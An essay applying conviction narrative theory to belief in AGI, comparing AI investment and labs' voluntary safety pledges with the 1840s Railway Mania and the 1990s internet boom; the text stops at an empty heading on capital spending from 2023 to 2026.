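# Conviction narratives about AGI, investment and the durability of safety commitments

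## Conviction narratives, AGI and voluntary safety commitments

Conviction narrative theory is a psychological account of how people decide when they cannot attach probabilities to what might happen. David Tuckett, an emeritus professor at University College London who has worked in both economics and psychoanalysis, developed it with colleagues, partly from interviews with fund managers. The theory holds that people in this position rely on a conviction narrative, a story in which a chain of causes leads from an action to an outcome they want, and which feels true enough to act on.

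The belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near is a good candidate for a conviction narrative. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have raised very large sums in the expectation of AGI, and they and their partners have spent heavily on data centres, chips and power supply. Several of these labs have also made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises to take or avoid some action for safety. No law compels the labs to keep them. One kind, the pause pledge, is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

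Investment in AI and voluntary safety commitments both draw on the belief that very powerful AI is coming. If people use the same story to justify both, what happens to the commitments when the story changes?

### Deciding without probabilities

In the standard theory of choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of an action, gives each one a probability and a value (its utility), multiplies the two and adds up the results. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) illustrates this with a burglar deciding whether to break into a house. He gives capture a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −8, and escape a probability of 0.8 and a utility of +3. The expected utility of the burglary is (0.2 × −8) + (0.8 × 3) = +0.8, which is above zero, so he breaks in.

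The arithmetic works only if the burglar can list the outcomes and has some basis for the 0.2. Under radical uncertainty he lacks one or both. Johnson and colleagues trace this uncertainty partly to the world and partly to the limits of the mind, and their reasons all seem to apply to AGI. Some processes change while people are still observing them, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Innovation depends on what particular individuals happen to think of. For most real problems, nobody can write down all the hypotheses, let alone weigh them.

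The distinction is old in economics. In their reply to critics, *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett quote a 1937 passage in which John Maynard Keynes contrasted roulette, where the odds are known, with matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, where "we simply do not know". They still hold that some futures are more plausible than others, even when nobody can assign probabilities to them.

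An obvious difficulty is that people publish probabilities for AGI arriving by particular dates. Johnson and colleagues expect such numbers to be improvised and to have little to do with how people behave. That is a strong claim, and a forecaster who plans her life around her own estimates would be a counterexample. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that a board cannot decide whether to approve a data centre from a forecast alone, because the forecast leaves out most of what would make the data centre profitable.

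In a commentary on the theory, Igor Grossmann, Ethan Meyers and Richard Eibach, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, argued that radical uncertainty can itself be part of a story, and that people sometimes have a motive for telling that story. Their example is vaccine sceptics who, after trials had shown that the COVID vaccines worked, insisted that nobody could judge the vaccines without long-term data. A company that would rather not commit to a numerical risk threshold has a similar motive to call the risk unmeasurable.

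### From a story to a decision

Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, describe four functions of a conviction narrative. It helps a person make sense of a situation and see an opportunity in it, simulate the consequences of acting, win support from other people, and stick to the decision afterwards when a loss threatens.

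The illustrations come from interviews that Tuckett conducted with 52 asset managers in 2007 and 2011. An asset manager has to find securities worth more than their price and guess what other investors will think of them later. The available information is practically endless, and keeping a security is as much a decision as selling it.

Tristan Cooper, one of the 52, was considering shares in a large construction company. His screening system had flagged it because the price had dropped after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. His rule in such cases was to look for sound companies in temporary disgrace. After analysing a lot of data, he visited the chief financial officer to see what kind of man he was, and found his explanation decent. Cooper reasoned that a company worth 2 billion euros can write off 60 million once without much harm, and he bought the shares. Tuckett and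 Nikolic set out his story as a causal chain: the market was prejudiced against the company, Cooper could see past the prejudice, the company had a plan, the plan would work, and other investors would then change their minds and pay more.

Six months later the company disclosed a second irregularity, of about 50 million. Cooper calculated that little had changed, since the two write-offs together came to 5.5 per cent of the company's value. He recalled that he held on for a while, probably because he trusted the finance chief and thought he was smarter than everyone else. Then people he knew began to sell, and he sold too, when the shares were down about 14 per cent. The price later recovered fully and kept rising.

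Cooper never found a mistake in his valuation, but he could no longer believe it while others were selling. His first judgement looks better in hindsight, and the same sale would have looked prudent if a third irregularity had come to light. Still, the case shows that other people's behaviour can be enough to make someone stop believing a story that nobody has refuted.

The theory explains this through two kinds of emotion that each part of a story evokes as a person rehearses it. Approach emotions such as excitement draw the person towards the imagined outcome, and avoidance emotions such as anxiety push them away from it. A person can feel both strongly at once, and acts when the approach emotions dominate. A decision-maker therefore needs a way to handle doubt as well as a reason for hope. The asset managers looked for limits to their possible losses and searched the histories of a company's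 staff for evidence of careful risk management, and a few hired private investigators.

Johnson and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the managers told at least one "attractor" story, about an exceptional chance of gain, and 88 per cent told at least one doubt-repelling story, in which the manager raises a worry and then answers it. Independent coders who examined 165 accounts of purchases from the 2007 interviews found references to the manager's own exceptional ability or effort in 45 per cent and to a limit on bad surprises in 27 per cent. These are recollections, and Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews cannot establish what the managers were thinking.

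### Divided and integrated states

A story that repels doubt may still be sound, because the doubt may have a good answer. Tuckett is concerned with cases where the doubt disappears without an answer, and he distinguishes two states of mind on that basis.

In an integrated state, a person feels doubt, stays curious about its source, and can still act. The person considers new information whether or not it fits the story. In a divided state, the person does not feel the doubt. Information that fits the story strengthens conviction, while conflicting information is blocked. Tuckett and Nikolic suppose that the blocked information persists where the person cannot reflect on it, and that it can return. If they are right, this kind of conviction should break suddenly rather than fade. They treat both states as dispositions that everyone has, with one or the other dominant at any moment.

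Groups can share a divided state. People pass on fragments of stories, such as a causal claim or a memorable analogy, until a group shares much of the same story. Tuckett and others have looked for signs of this state in the disappearance of anxious words from financial texts before the 2008 crisis. Chloe Campbell and Peter Fonagy, psychologists at University College London, add that once a belief marks who belongs to a group, contrary evidence from outsiders can deepen mistrust instead of changing minds.

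Johnson and colleagues write that "conviction is not good or bad in itself". They cite Hamlet, who had too little of it, and novice investors who trade so often that fees consume their gains. They recommend something close to what Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett call "constructive doubt" in the title of a 2022 article. A person adopts a story provisionally, acts on it as an experiment, keeps collecting evidence, and changes course when the evidence clearly justifies it. Organisations can make this easier or harder. Johnson and colleagues note that an organisation's structure and normal practices can shift its people towards either state.

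A pause pledge looks like constructive doubt in writing, because it states what evidence would stop the company before anyone has had to give anything up. But the same pledge can also serve as a doubt-repelling story. Someone raises the worry about catastrophe, someone else answers that the company has a policy, and work continues. The wording doesn't show which role the pledge plays. That becomes clear only when acting on new information would require a large sacrifice.

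### What the experiments found

The interviews cannot separate a story from the decision it accompanies, so experiments have to provide more of the evidence. According to financial theory, a share price already reflects public news, so old news should not affect a forecast. Several of the experiments that Johnson and colleagues report use this prediction to test whether people forecast by extending a story, in which case old news would affect their forecasts.

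In one set of studies, participants read about fictitious companies that had received good or bad news before the latest price quotation. Without news, participants expected the price to rise 4.3 per cent over two weeks. They expected a rise of 10.1 per cent after good news and a fall of 5.9 per cent after bad news. Real markets drift a little after news and then drift back, so well-informed participants should have predicted a smaller gap over a longer period. Instead they predicted a larger one, with a rise of 16.1 per cent over a year after good news and a fall of 5.9 per cent after bad news. They seem to have sorted the companies into good and bad ones. News about the future also affected their forecasts more than news about the past. They expected a one-year gain of 17.5 per cent after a revision to next quarter's projected earnings, compared with 14.7 per cent after a revision to last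 quarter's actual earnings. The more positive forecasts came with more approach emotion, which motivated decisions to invest.

Explanations had a similar effect. Participants projected a price trend further when the experimenters gave a cause for it, and further still when the cause lay inside the company. Even when the experimenters told them a change was random, they expected it to continue to some extent. Without an explanation, they treated rises more like meaningful signals and falls more like noise. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry could feed bubbles, since only rises would build on themselves.

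In the experiment most relevant to doubt, participants learned that one government policy was likelier than another, with odds of about 75 to 25. Their forecasts of market prices changed a great deal when the experimenters varied the effect of the likelier policy, but did not change at all when they varied the effect of the less likely one. The participants had in effect treated a 75 per cent chance as a certainty. Fritz Breithaupt and three colleagues at Indiana University and Kennesaw State University objected that people can keep several stories in mind, as readers of thrillers do. Johnson and colleagues replied that people consider several futures one at a time and then adopt one, and that the alternative still made participants less confident in forecasts that ignored it. However, people do reason across several possibilities when one of them involves danger or a moral violation, and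 expertise may also help them do so. A catastrophe caused by AI would be a danger, so it is not obvious that people would treat its probability as zero.

In another finding, investors were more confident in a product predicted to return exactly 8 per cent than in one predicted to return 3 to 13 per cent, but they trusted the forecaster less once precise forecasts had proved unreliable. Confidently predicting a date for AGI might similarly win support early but reduce trust if the date passes without AGI.

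The experiments described here mostly gave individuals short tasks, many of them involving invented companies, and none studied a board of directors. They provide fairly good evidence that people forecast with stories, but weaker evidence for the divided state. None of them induced or measured that state, and Tuckett and Nikolic listed manipulating states of mind as future work.

### What the critics said

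Twenty-seven groups of commentators responded to the 2023 article. By the authors' count, all of them accepted that stories matter in decisions. They disagreed about how much the theory explains.

Leigh Caldwell wanted a formal model that would put a number on the strength of each causal link and a single emotional value on each event. Newell and Szollosi wondered whether conviction narrative theory was a theory of everything or of nothing, and King asked whether a general theory of decisions under radical uncertainty was possible at all. Johnson and colleagues conceded that their theory cannot generate choices from a set of inputs, as expected utility theory can, and that nobody could yet run it on a computer. They aim to explain decisions rather than predict them, and they compare the theory to a car, whose inventor arranged existing parts in a new way. They were wary of Caldwell's single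 emotional value because it resembles utility under another name. A theory that fits a kept safety commitment and a broken one equally well predicts neither, so any forecast about such commitments needs further assumptions.

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, doubted that stories drive individual decisions. He thought the mind invents them from moment to moment, often to justify what a person is doing anyway. He observed that people overlook obvious flaws in stories. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer two, although the ark was Noah's. He argued that such errors should be harder to miss if people stored knowledge as stories. Johnson and colleagues agreed that people invent stories after the fact, and that the story a person tells may differ from the one that motivated them. But they replied that people do store causal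 beliefs, such as that bees sting and fertiliser makes crops grow. They added that changing one part of a story in an experiment changes the decision that follows, and that people choose differently when they expect to have to justify their choice.

Chater's objection seems the most serious for a study of AI companies. A chief executive's essay about AGI is a public justification by someone with a lot of money at stake. It is good evidence of what the company tells people but much weaker evidence of why it acted.

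Matthew Ford and John Kay, of St John's College, Oxford, questioned whether conviction narrative theory conflicts with classical decision theory. They pointed out that classical decision theory does not describe how anyone decides. It assumes that people already know what they want in every situation, and shows that if their preferences are consistent, one can represent them as maximising utility. A theory of stories could explain where those preferences come from without contradicting this. Johnson and colleagues accepted the point about the formal theory, but replied that economists and policymakers routinely treat it as a psychological theory, as Gary Becker did in his 1968 theory of crime. Daniel Greco, a philosopher at Yale, saw a double standard in requiring users of probability to list every possible outcome while letting users of stories start from a handful of candidates. Johnson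 and colleagues granted that both sides may use shortcuts. Greco exempted the rounding experiments from his criticism.

An investor who buys AI shares on an estimated probability and one who buys on a story may make the same purchase, but their reactions to bad news might distinguish them. Someone who weighs probabilities should usually adjust a little with each piece of bad news, while someone in a divided state should ignore it for some time and then change abruptly.

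### The causal links of the AGI story

Tuckett and Nikolic's treatment of Cooper suggests examining the AGI story by writing it out link by link. The common version is as follows. More computing power and data produce more capable models and eventually AGI. Customers pay enough for capability to cover its cost. The first company to reach AGI takes most of the gains. Somebody will build AGI anyway, so a careful developer should be in the lead. Few people are equally confident in every part, and investors do not need to believe the same parts as the people who write the safety commitments.

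| Link | Role in investment | Role in safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| Scale brings capability | Essential: otherwise a larger data centre buys nothing new | Essential to a pause pledge: otherwise no model ever reaches the danger threshold |
| Capability brings revenue | Essential, and soon enough to pay for the chips before they are obsolete | Supplies no reason for a promise, but pays for keeping it |
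| The first mover gains most | Explains the haste, and the high price of a stake in one company | Works against promises, since it raises the cost of each month's delay |
| A careful developer should lead | Unnecessary | Gives a company a reason to promise, and a reason to relax the promise if a careless rival catches up |

Safety promises also depend on the belief that capability brings danger, which the case for investment does not require. If politicians, investors or staff stop believing this but keep their other beliefs, the promises lose their basis while the case for spending remains intact. No corresponding change would undermine the spending alone, because if people stop believing that scale brings capability, both the spending and the pause pledge lose their purpose.

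The link about the careful developer is unusual because it lets a company combine safety and speed in one story, with going fast as a way of being careful. For staff who worry about AI, this story can repel doubt as the asset managers' stories did. It also leads naturally to a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a commitment if its rivals do not match it. The reasoning is coherent, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone worse. But the clause makes the commitment depend on rivals' conduct, which the company itself usually judges.

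Timing also weakens pause pledges. A developer gives up almost nothing by making one while its models are far from the threshold. The sacrifice comes when its models reach the threshold, which, according to the narrative, is also when revenue is growing and its lead is worth most.

### Three reversals and three predictions

A narrative reversal occurs when investors, politicians or company staff abandon the dominant story for another. Its effect on voluntary safety commitments depends on which of these groups changes its view.

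Investors may come to doubt the returns, even while fully accepting that models will keep improving, if they conclude that customers will not pay enough or that competition will drive prices down. This doubt does not change the belief in danger, but it makes money scarce for both safety work and racing.

Politicians can shift their focus from AGI's dangers to national competitiveness while still expecting AGI to arrive. They begin to describe it as a contest between countries, in which moving first is a national interest. Spending continues or grows, but companies' voluntary safety commitments lose much of their intended audience. A company that keeps one may now have to explain why it is slowing its own country down.

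Alarm about danger may also grow after an accident or a jump in capability. This is the only reversal that strengthens the reason for the promises, but it is less clear whether it strengthens the promises themselves. A company might tighten them, or it might argue that the careful developer has to stay ahead in such a dangerous period. Reversals can also overlap, with investors losing confidence in the same months that the public becomes frightened.

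Three rival predictions follow about when promises give way.

One hypothesis is that voluntary safety commitments erode in booms because companies are racing each other. When money is plentiful and rivals release models every few months, leading looks most valuable and companies lose the most by delaying. Formal models of technology races also include this mechanism. If this is right, companies would weaken their commitments while funding is rising, cite competitors when they do so, and find restraint easier after a crash.

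The opposite prediction is that companies weaken their safety commitments in busts, when money is short. Safety research uses staff and computing power that could earn revenue, and a company struggling to raise funding will cut work that does not. Commitments should then weaken after funding falls, and commitments to spend on safety should fail before commitments to refrain from something. Pledges to pause complicate this second prediction, because withholding a release can cost more than any research budget.

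The remaining prediction is that the story matters less than the legal and competitive structure of the promise: whether anyone can enforce it, whether it contains a competitor clause, who decides that a condition has been met, and how many rivals would have to keep it too. A promise with no enforcement and an easy exit should then weaken in boom and bust alike, as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome, while a legally binding promise should outlast a change of mood. Chater's objection would favour this prediction, with the story serving only to justify the company's decisions in public.

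These explanations will be difficult to tell apart because the political mood, funding and the intensity of competition tend to change together. The informative cases are those in which only one of them changes. If a company rewrites a promise after the political mood has turned, while its funding, rivals and legal duties are much the same, the story probably contributed to the rewrite. If promises with different structures fare differently under the same story, their structure contributed to the difference.

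## Railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s

British investors in the 1840s put very large sums into railways because they expected the new technology to transform the economy. American investors did the same with the internet in the 1990s. Both technologies did transform the economy, but many of the investors lost most of their money. Since both booms are over, we can compare what people believed with what happened, and ask whether a conviction narrative explains the difference.

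### The Railway Mania

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission to build, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The mileage that Parliament approved each year is therefore a rough measure of enthusiasm. It approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850. The figures come from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a long history of what became known as the Railway Mania.

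Private individuals supplied almost all the money. In 1847, the peak year for construction, they spent about £44 million on railways, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko estimates that total spending, relative to the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4 to $5 trillion for the modern United States. The investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

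Odlyzko describes most of these people as new to the share market. But the economic historians Campbell and Turner examined extensive investor records for *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* and could class very few of the investors as naive. Both descriptions may be right, since a first-time buyer of shares can still be well informed.

Investors who remembered the 1830s had also seen doubters proved wrong. Britain had a railway mania in the middle of that decade, about half the size of the later one. Share prices collapsed then too, but the lines opened, many did well, and within a few years people concluded that investors had given up too early. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) treats the episode as a wildly speculative mania that made money for its investors.

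Railway expansion had many doubters in the 1840s. One railway newspaper mocked the investors in a company whose first subscriber was Mill, recommending that it build a branch line to Bedlam, the London asylum, for their convenience. In autumn 1845 William Aytoun published a satirical story about two idlers who promote an imaginary Scottish railway. By then many sceptics had called for a halt to further expansion, but that autumn saw the largest rush of new proposals. Odlyzko argues that the most influential critics misunderstood where the danger lay, and that their warnings may even have increased investment.

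Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have shown the real danger. British railways earned about £6 million in 1845. For the planned lines to pay what investors expected, revenue had to reach about £60 million by the early 1850s, which was more than a tenth of national income and about as much as the whole country paid in tax. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Hardly anyone did this sum, which Odlyzko explains by saying that people were absorbed in the problems of construction and gave little thought to the industry that would exist afterward. They also trusted the "traffic takers", surveyors who forecast a line's revenue from the existing traffic on roads and canals. Their forecasts had been very accurate in the 1830s but were badly wrong in the 1840s.

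The speculative excitement faded during 1846 without any single disclosure turning opinion, and share prices then slid for several years while companies struggled to pay for the lines they had started. Turner's *Railway Mania* (2011), a short note on his colleague Campbell's research, describes prices doubling between 1843 and 1845 and collapsing over the rest of the decade. Spending took much longer to fall. Even in 1850, with investors in despair, railway investment was higher than in any year before 1845, because finishing a line would bring a small return and abandoning it would bring none.

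Charlotte Brontë's railway shares were issued at £50 and once reached £120. At the end of 1849 they stood at £20, and she doubted that they would pay a dividend. Darwin's main railway holding had by then fallen about 55 per cent from its peak. The Economist concluded in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the age mechanically and scientifically, but that "commercially, they are great failures".

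The network survived and grew. Enthusiasts in 1845 had imagined it expanding from 2,400 miles of track to between 20,000 and 30,000 by about 1850. Britain reached about 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. By 1905, annual railway revenue in Britain and Ireland was £109 million, well above the £60 million that had once seemed absurd. By 1894, there were two railways in a valley that readers had identified with Aytoun's imaginary one. Contemporaries and later observers thought the system inefficient, although Odlyzko (2016) suspects that central planners in the 1840s would have done worse, because so few experts understood how railways affected the economy.

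### The internet and telecoms boom

The public phase of the internet boom began on 9 August 1995, when Netscape, a maker of web browsers, first sold shares to the public. The share price more than doubled by the end of the day. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, closed at 1,005. The index peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by 23 September 2002. That was a loss of 77 per cent, or $4.4 trillion in market value, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch in *Bubbles and Crashes*.

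Investors shared a story that Goldfarb and Kirsch call "get big fast". They believed that an internet company should spend heavily to attract visitors before its rivals did, and that profits would follow once it was large. The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35 per cent more than Toys "R" Us. Its sales for all of 1999 were $30 million, as much as Toys "R" Us sold in a single day. The chief executive of eToys said openly that the company was losing money on purpose to build its brand.

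Share listings raised much of the money. Taffler and Tuckett (2003), in *Internet stocks as "phantastic objects"*, count 69 internet listings in the three years after Netscape's and 325 in the following year and a half. Shares in the second group rose by about 90 per cent on average on their first day of trading. Venture capitalists were often inexperienced. Those with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2000.

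Telecoms companies were meanwhile building the networks that all this activity would need, encouraged by a false claim about traffic growth. Executives at WorldCom, whose UUNET division carried a large share of internet traffic, told audiences for years that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and about 310,000-fold in five years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, or growing about 32-fold in five years. Companies laid long-distance fibre across the United States at a cost that Odlyzko puts on the order of $100 billion, and European mobile operators spent a similar sum on 3G licences. He considers the fibre investors' error more glaring than the railway investors' because a very simple argument would have exposed it.

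As in the 1840s, the doubts were public. Fortune predicted a "confidence-shattering crash" in April 1996, and two years later The Economist and the Financial Times both described a serious bubble in American asset prices. The New York Times responded with an editorial defending the country's pride, and Newsweek mocked The Economist. Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, instead conceded in March 1999 that internet shares might well be a bubble, but argued that the real risk was missing a much larger gain, reasoning that allowed investors to accept the warnings and still buy.

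Taffler and Tuckett credit the turn in opinion to "Burning Up", which the financial weekly Barron's published on 18 March 2000. The magazine used long-available figures to calculate that at least a quarter of the internet companies it examined would run out of cash within a year. But the Dow Jones internet index had peaked eight days earlier, so the article cannot have started the fall. It may have given already nervous investors a reason they could repeat to one another.

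An index of 400 internet companies lost 80 per cent of its value in nine months. eToys shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq did not regain its peak until January 2018. Many small investors had bought shares with borrowed money, which magnified their losses. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to trade with borrowed money than customers of Merrill Lynch's full-service business.

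The boom left behind Amazon, an internet that kept growing, and a great deal of fibre, much of it still unused years later. Some sceptics were wrong too. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. People who doubted the technology were wrong in both booms, but those who doubted that revenue would arrive in time to pay investors were right. In the AGI story, the second doubt applies to the claim that capability will lead to revenue.

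The delay between investment and revenue may cost AI investors more than it cost their predecessors. Track and fibre last for decades, so they can still earn money if customers arrive late. LIMS's *AI's double bubble trouble* cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years.

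### Which innovations produce bubbles

Railways and the internet alone cannot show what causes speculative booms, because technologies that nobody speculated in may share their features. Goldfarb and Kirsch, of the University of Maryland's business school, therefore studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not a boom had followed. They took the innovations from research on long economic cycles, and read newspapers and financial histories to learn how people at the time expected to profit from each one. They then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery.

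Some of the innovations produced bubbles and others, such as the laser and polyester, did not. Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty** about how anyone will make money. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the profits from radio would go to broadcasters, makers of radio sets or makers of transmitters, so investors could find a reason to buy all three.
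- **Pure plays**, meaning companies whose fortunes depend on the one technology and whose shares people can buy.
- **A unifying story**, often set off by a public event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies listed their shares.
- **Novice investors**, who are more likely to buy when they have used the product and feel that they understand it.

Electric arc lighting provides their best comparison, because the same technology was financed in two different share markets. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879 and amazed the city. Wealthy local businessmen funded his company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone else could buy, and no bubble followed. In London, a company set up to exploit Brush's patents created regional offshoots. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and gave traders up to two weeks to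 pay, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and the bubble burst that May.

Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that the factors make a bubble more likely, but they treat none as necessary or sufficient. Their definition of a bubble weakens the result. They distinguish a bubble from an ordinary boom and bust by whether investors were fooled, and in practice they call an episode a bubble if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story. Two of the four factors are therefore partly built into the definition of what they are meant to explain. The comparison between Cleveland and London doesn't depend on this definition, since prices soared and crashed in only one of them. The Railway Mania fits less well if Campbell and Turner are right that few of its investors were naive.

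AI matches some of the factors better than others. It is still unclear whether most of the profit will go to chip makers, cloud companies, model developers or the businesses that use the models. The prospect of AGI is one story that covers them all, and almost any investor can try a chatbot. Pure plays were scarcer for most of the boom, because several frontier labs were private, and Microsoft and Alphabet have large businesses besides AI. The labs raised most of their early money from large companies and professional funds, which is closer to Cleveland than to London. A lab that lists its shares moves closer to the London pattern.

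### Internet shares as "phantastic objects"

Richard Taffler, a professor of finance, and Tuckett wrote their account of the internet boom soon after the crash, and it contains an early version of the divided state. They argue that internet shares became "phantastic objects". In psychoanalysis, a "phantasy" is an unconscious imagined scene in which a wish comes true, and a phantastic object is something that appeals mainly because of such wishes. On this view, investors felt that owning internet shares would turn an ordinary person into an exceptional one, and the expected return mattered less to them.

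Taffler and Tuckett divide the internet boom into five phases. In the first, internet shares appeared as exciting new objects, and Netscape's founder was pictured barefoot on the cover of Time. Investors then rushed to own the shares, partly because they feared being left out. In the third phase, they defended their belief in the shares against evidence by ignoring bad news, seeing only the good side, or accusing critics of envy. In the fourth, they panicked, and the shares became embarrassing to own. In the last, they looked for someone to blame and preferred not to think about the episode. This made it harder to learn from and may have led them to undervalue the surviving companies.

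Some of the pricing evidence is hard to explain in any other way. Shares in companies that added ".com" to their names rose 63 per cent, after adjusting for market movements, in the five days around the announcement. The gain did not depend on how much business the companies did online, and those whose main business had nothing to do with the internet gained the most. Another study found that the more an internet company lost, the more highly investors valued it. That result is easier to explain, since a company that spends heavily on research and marketing will report losses while building something valuable.

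The theory's claims about the unconscious have much less support. Taffler and Tuckett worked from press coverage, analysts' reports and other people's studies of prices, and interpreted them after the outcome was known. The quotations they collected show contempt for critics, but an investor who had honestly considered a warning and rejected it might have sounded just as contemptuous.

### Prices that rise and fall without a mistake

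The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain the same prices without assuming that anyone was irrational. Part of their explanation uses a standard formula for the value of a share, price = D / (r − g), where D is the annual dividend, r is the investor's discount rate for future income and g is the dividend's growth rate. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives an example with a dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent. If growth is certain to be 5 per cent, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent, average growth is still 5 per cent, but the two possible prices are $11.11 and $100, which average $55.56.

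Uncertainty therefore raises the price, because a very good outcome adds much more value than a very bad one removes. It also makes the price sensitive to small changes of opinion. If investors lower their estimate of the chance of 9 per cent growth from 50 to 40 per cent, the value falls by 16 per cent, to $46.67, without anyone having made an error.

The fuller model, from Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explains why a fall should follow the rise. An economy uses an old technology, and a new one appears that may raise or lower productivity by an unknown amount. Adopting it everywhere at once would be too risky, so people try it on a small scale and learn. At a later date they adopt it throughout the economy if their estimate of the gain is at least

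−log(1 − κ) / A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the cost of converting to the new technology, γ is people's aversion to risk (assumed to be greater than 1), σ² is the uncertainty that remains, and A is a positive number that is larger when more time remains to use the technology. People wait for a larger expected gain when conversion costs more, they are more averse to risk, or more uncertainty remains.

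While few companies use the technology, its failure would hurt only those few. Investors can spread this risk across many holdings, so they ask for little compensation and pay high prices. Good news about productivity pushes prices higher still. But the same news also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then a disappointment would hurt everyone at once. Investors cannot diversify away that risk, so they demand a higher return for bearing it, and prices fall, most of all for the new companies.

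Investors in this model never expect a crash. They earn a fair return on average across all new technologies, including those that fail. The pattern looks like a bubble partly because historians pick out the technologies that succeeded.

The model also predicts that beta, a measure of how strongly a group of shares moves with the rest of the market, will rise sharply as large-scale adoption approaches, and so will volatility. Pástor and Veronesi tested this on American railroads before the Civil War and on the internet, using the Nasdaq to represent the new economy and the older American exchanges to represent the old one.

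| | Internet | American railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new companies | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 | From about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856 |
| Volatility of the new companies | From 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002 | Sharp rise in 1857, to 33.5% |
| Volatility of the others | From 8% in 1995 to 21% in late 2002 | Sharp rise in 1857, to 23.1% |
| Fall in prices | Nasdaq back to its 1996 level by October 2002, after quadrupling | 58% for railroads and 34% for others, June 1853 to October 1857 |
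| Implied date of large-scale adoption | 2002 | About 1857 |

The railroad estimates are rough, since few companies had regular price records before 1848 and a banking panic also struck in 1857. A larger limitation, which Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge, is that their model cannot explain why companies laid so much fibre that nobody used, because it assumes that people invest only a negligible amount in the new technology while they learn about it. They accept that irrationality may have contributed to the overbuilding. This limitation matters a good deal for AI, because the model covers share prices but not the building of data centres.

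### Separating the two explanations

Pástor and Veronesi found that in their two American cases, the risk that investors cannot diversify rose before prices fell, as their model predicts. They doubt that psychological theories would predict this. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, built a daily share index for the British mania and found little evidence that the growing likelihood of adoption had caused the pattern in prices. The model thus fits American railroads better than the larger British boom.

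Another test is whether prices ignored information that investors already had. Odlyzko's revenue sum and the Barron's calculation both used publicly available figures, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which investors use what they know. Campbell, however, found in *Myopic rationality in a Mania* (2012) that railway investors forecast changes in dividends well over the short term but badly over the longer term, and acted sensibly given those forecasts. His results are still compatible with a conviction narrative, because an investor who held one might follow next year's dividend closely without asking whether there would be enough demand to fill all the trains.

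Records of who bought and sold should be more revealing than prices. Insiders did not sell in time during the Railway Mania, as they should have if they were exploiting a credulous public. Campbell and Turner found that railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. That fits a sincere belief shared by insiders and outsiders, but it also fits a reasonable bet that went wrong. *Riding the Bubble or Taken for a Ride* (Quinn and Turner, 2021) tracked 12,000 investors in the British bicycle share boom of the 1890s and found that the informed ones cut their holdings substantially, so at least in that boom, some people had doubts and acted on them.

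Neither explanation accounts for all of this evidence. The rational model explains why prices can be high and unstable when a technology is new, but a shared story better explains the name changes, the unused fibre and the calculations that nobody did. The two explanations also differ on what a fall in AI shares would mean. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, valuations fall as the technology's importance becomes clear, so AI shares could drop while investors believe in AI as firmly as ever. A price fall alone is therefore weak evidence that the narrative has reversed.

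### Restraint during a boom

Both booms put pressure on some form of restraint, though neither tested a pledge like the frontier labs' safety commitments. Parliament examined every railway scheme at length, chiefly to protect landowners, and still approved a record mileage in 1846, after sceptics had called for a halt. Twenty years later, investors funded about the same amount of new track. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) attributes that boom partly to opaque accounting and looser government regulation.

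The rules became stricter after London's lighting bubble burst. The crash had weakened the electric lighting industry and given the gas companies an opportunity. With their encouragement, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and London lagged behind Paris and New York in electric lighting into the 1890s. These rules covered land, accounts and lighting franchises, so they are only indirect evidence about spending on safety.

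The closest parallel to a voluntary commitment comes from the investment banks of the 1990s. Leading banks had usually declined to sell shares in very risky companies, because a failure would damage their reputation. No law required this caution. As the internet boom went on, the six most prestigious banks took on more of these companies, and an internet company eventually became over 40 per cent more likely to have one of the six as its underwriter. The banks gave up their caution while money was plentiful and rivals were earning large fees, which is consistent with the first of the three predictions about safety promises.

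## From the AGI story to capital spending, 2023 to mid-2026

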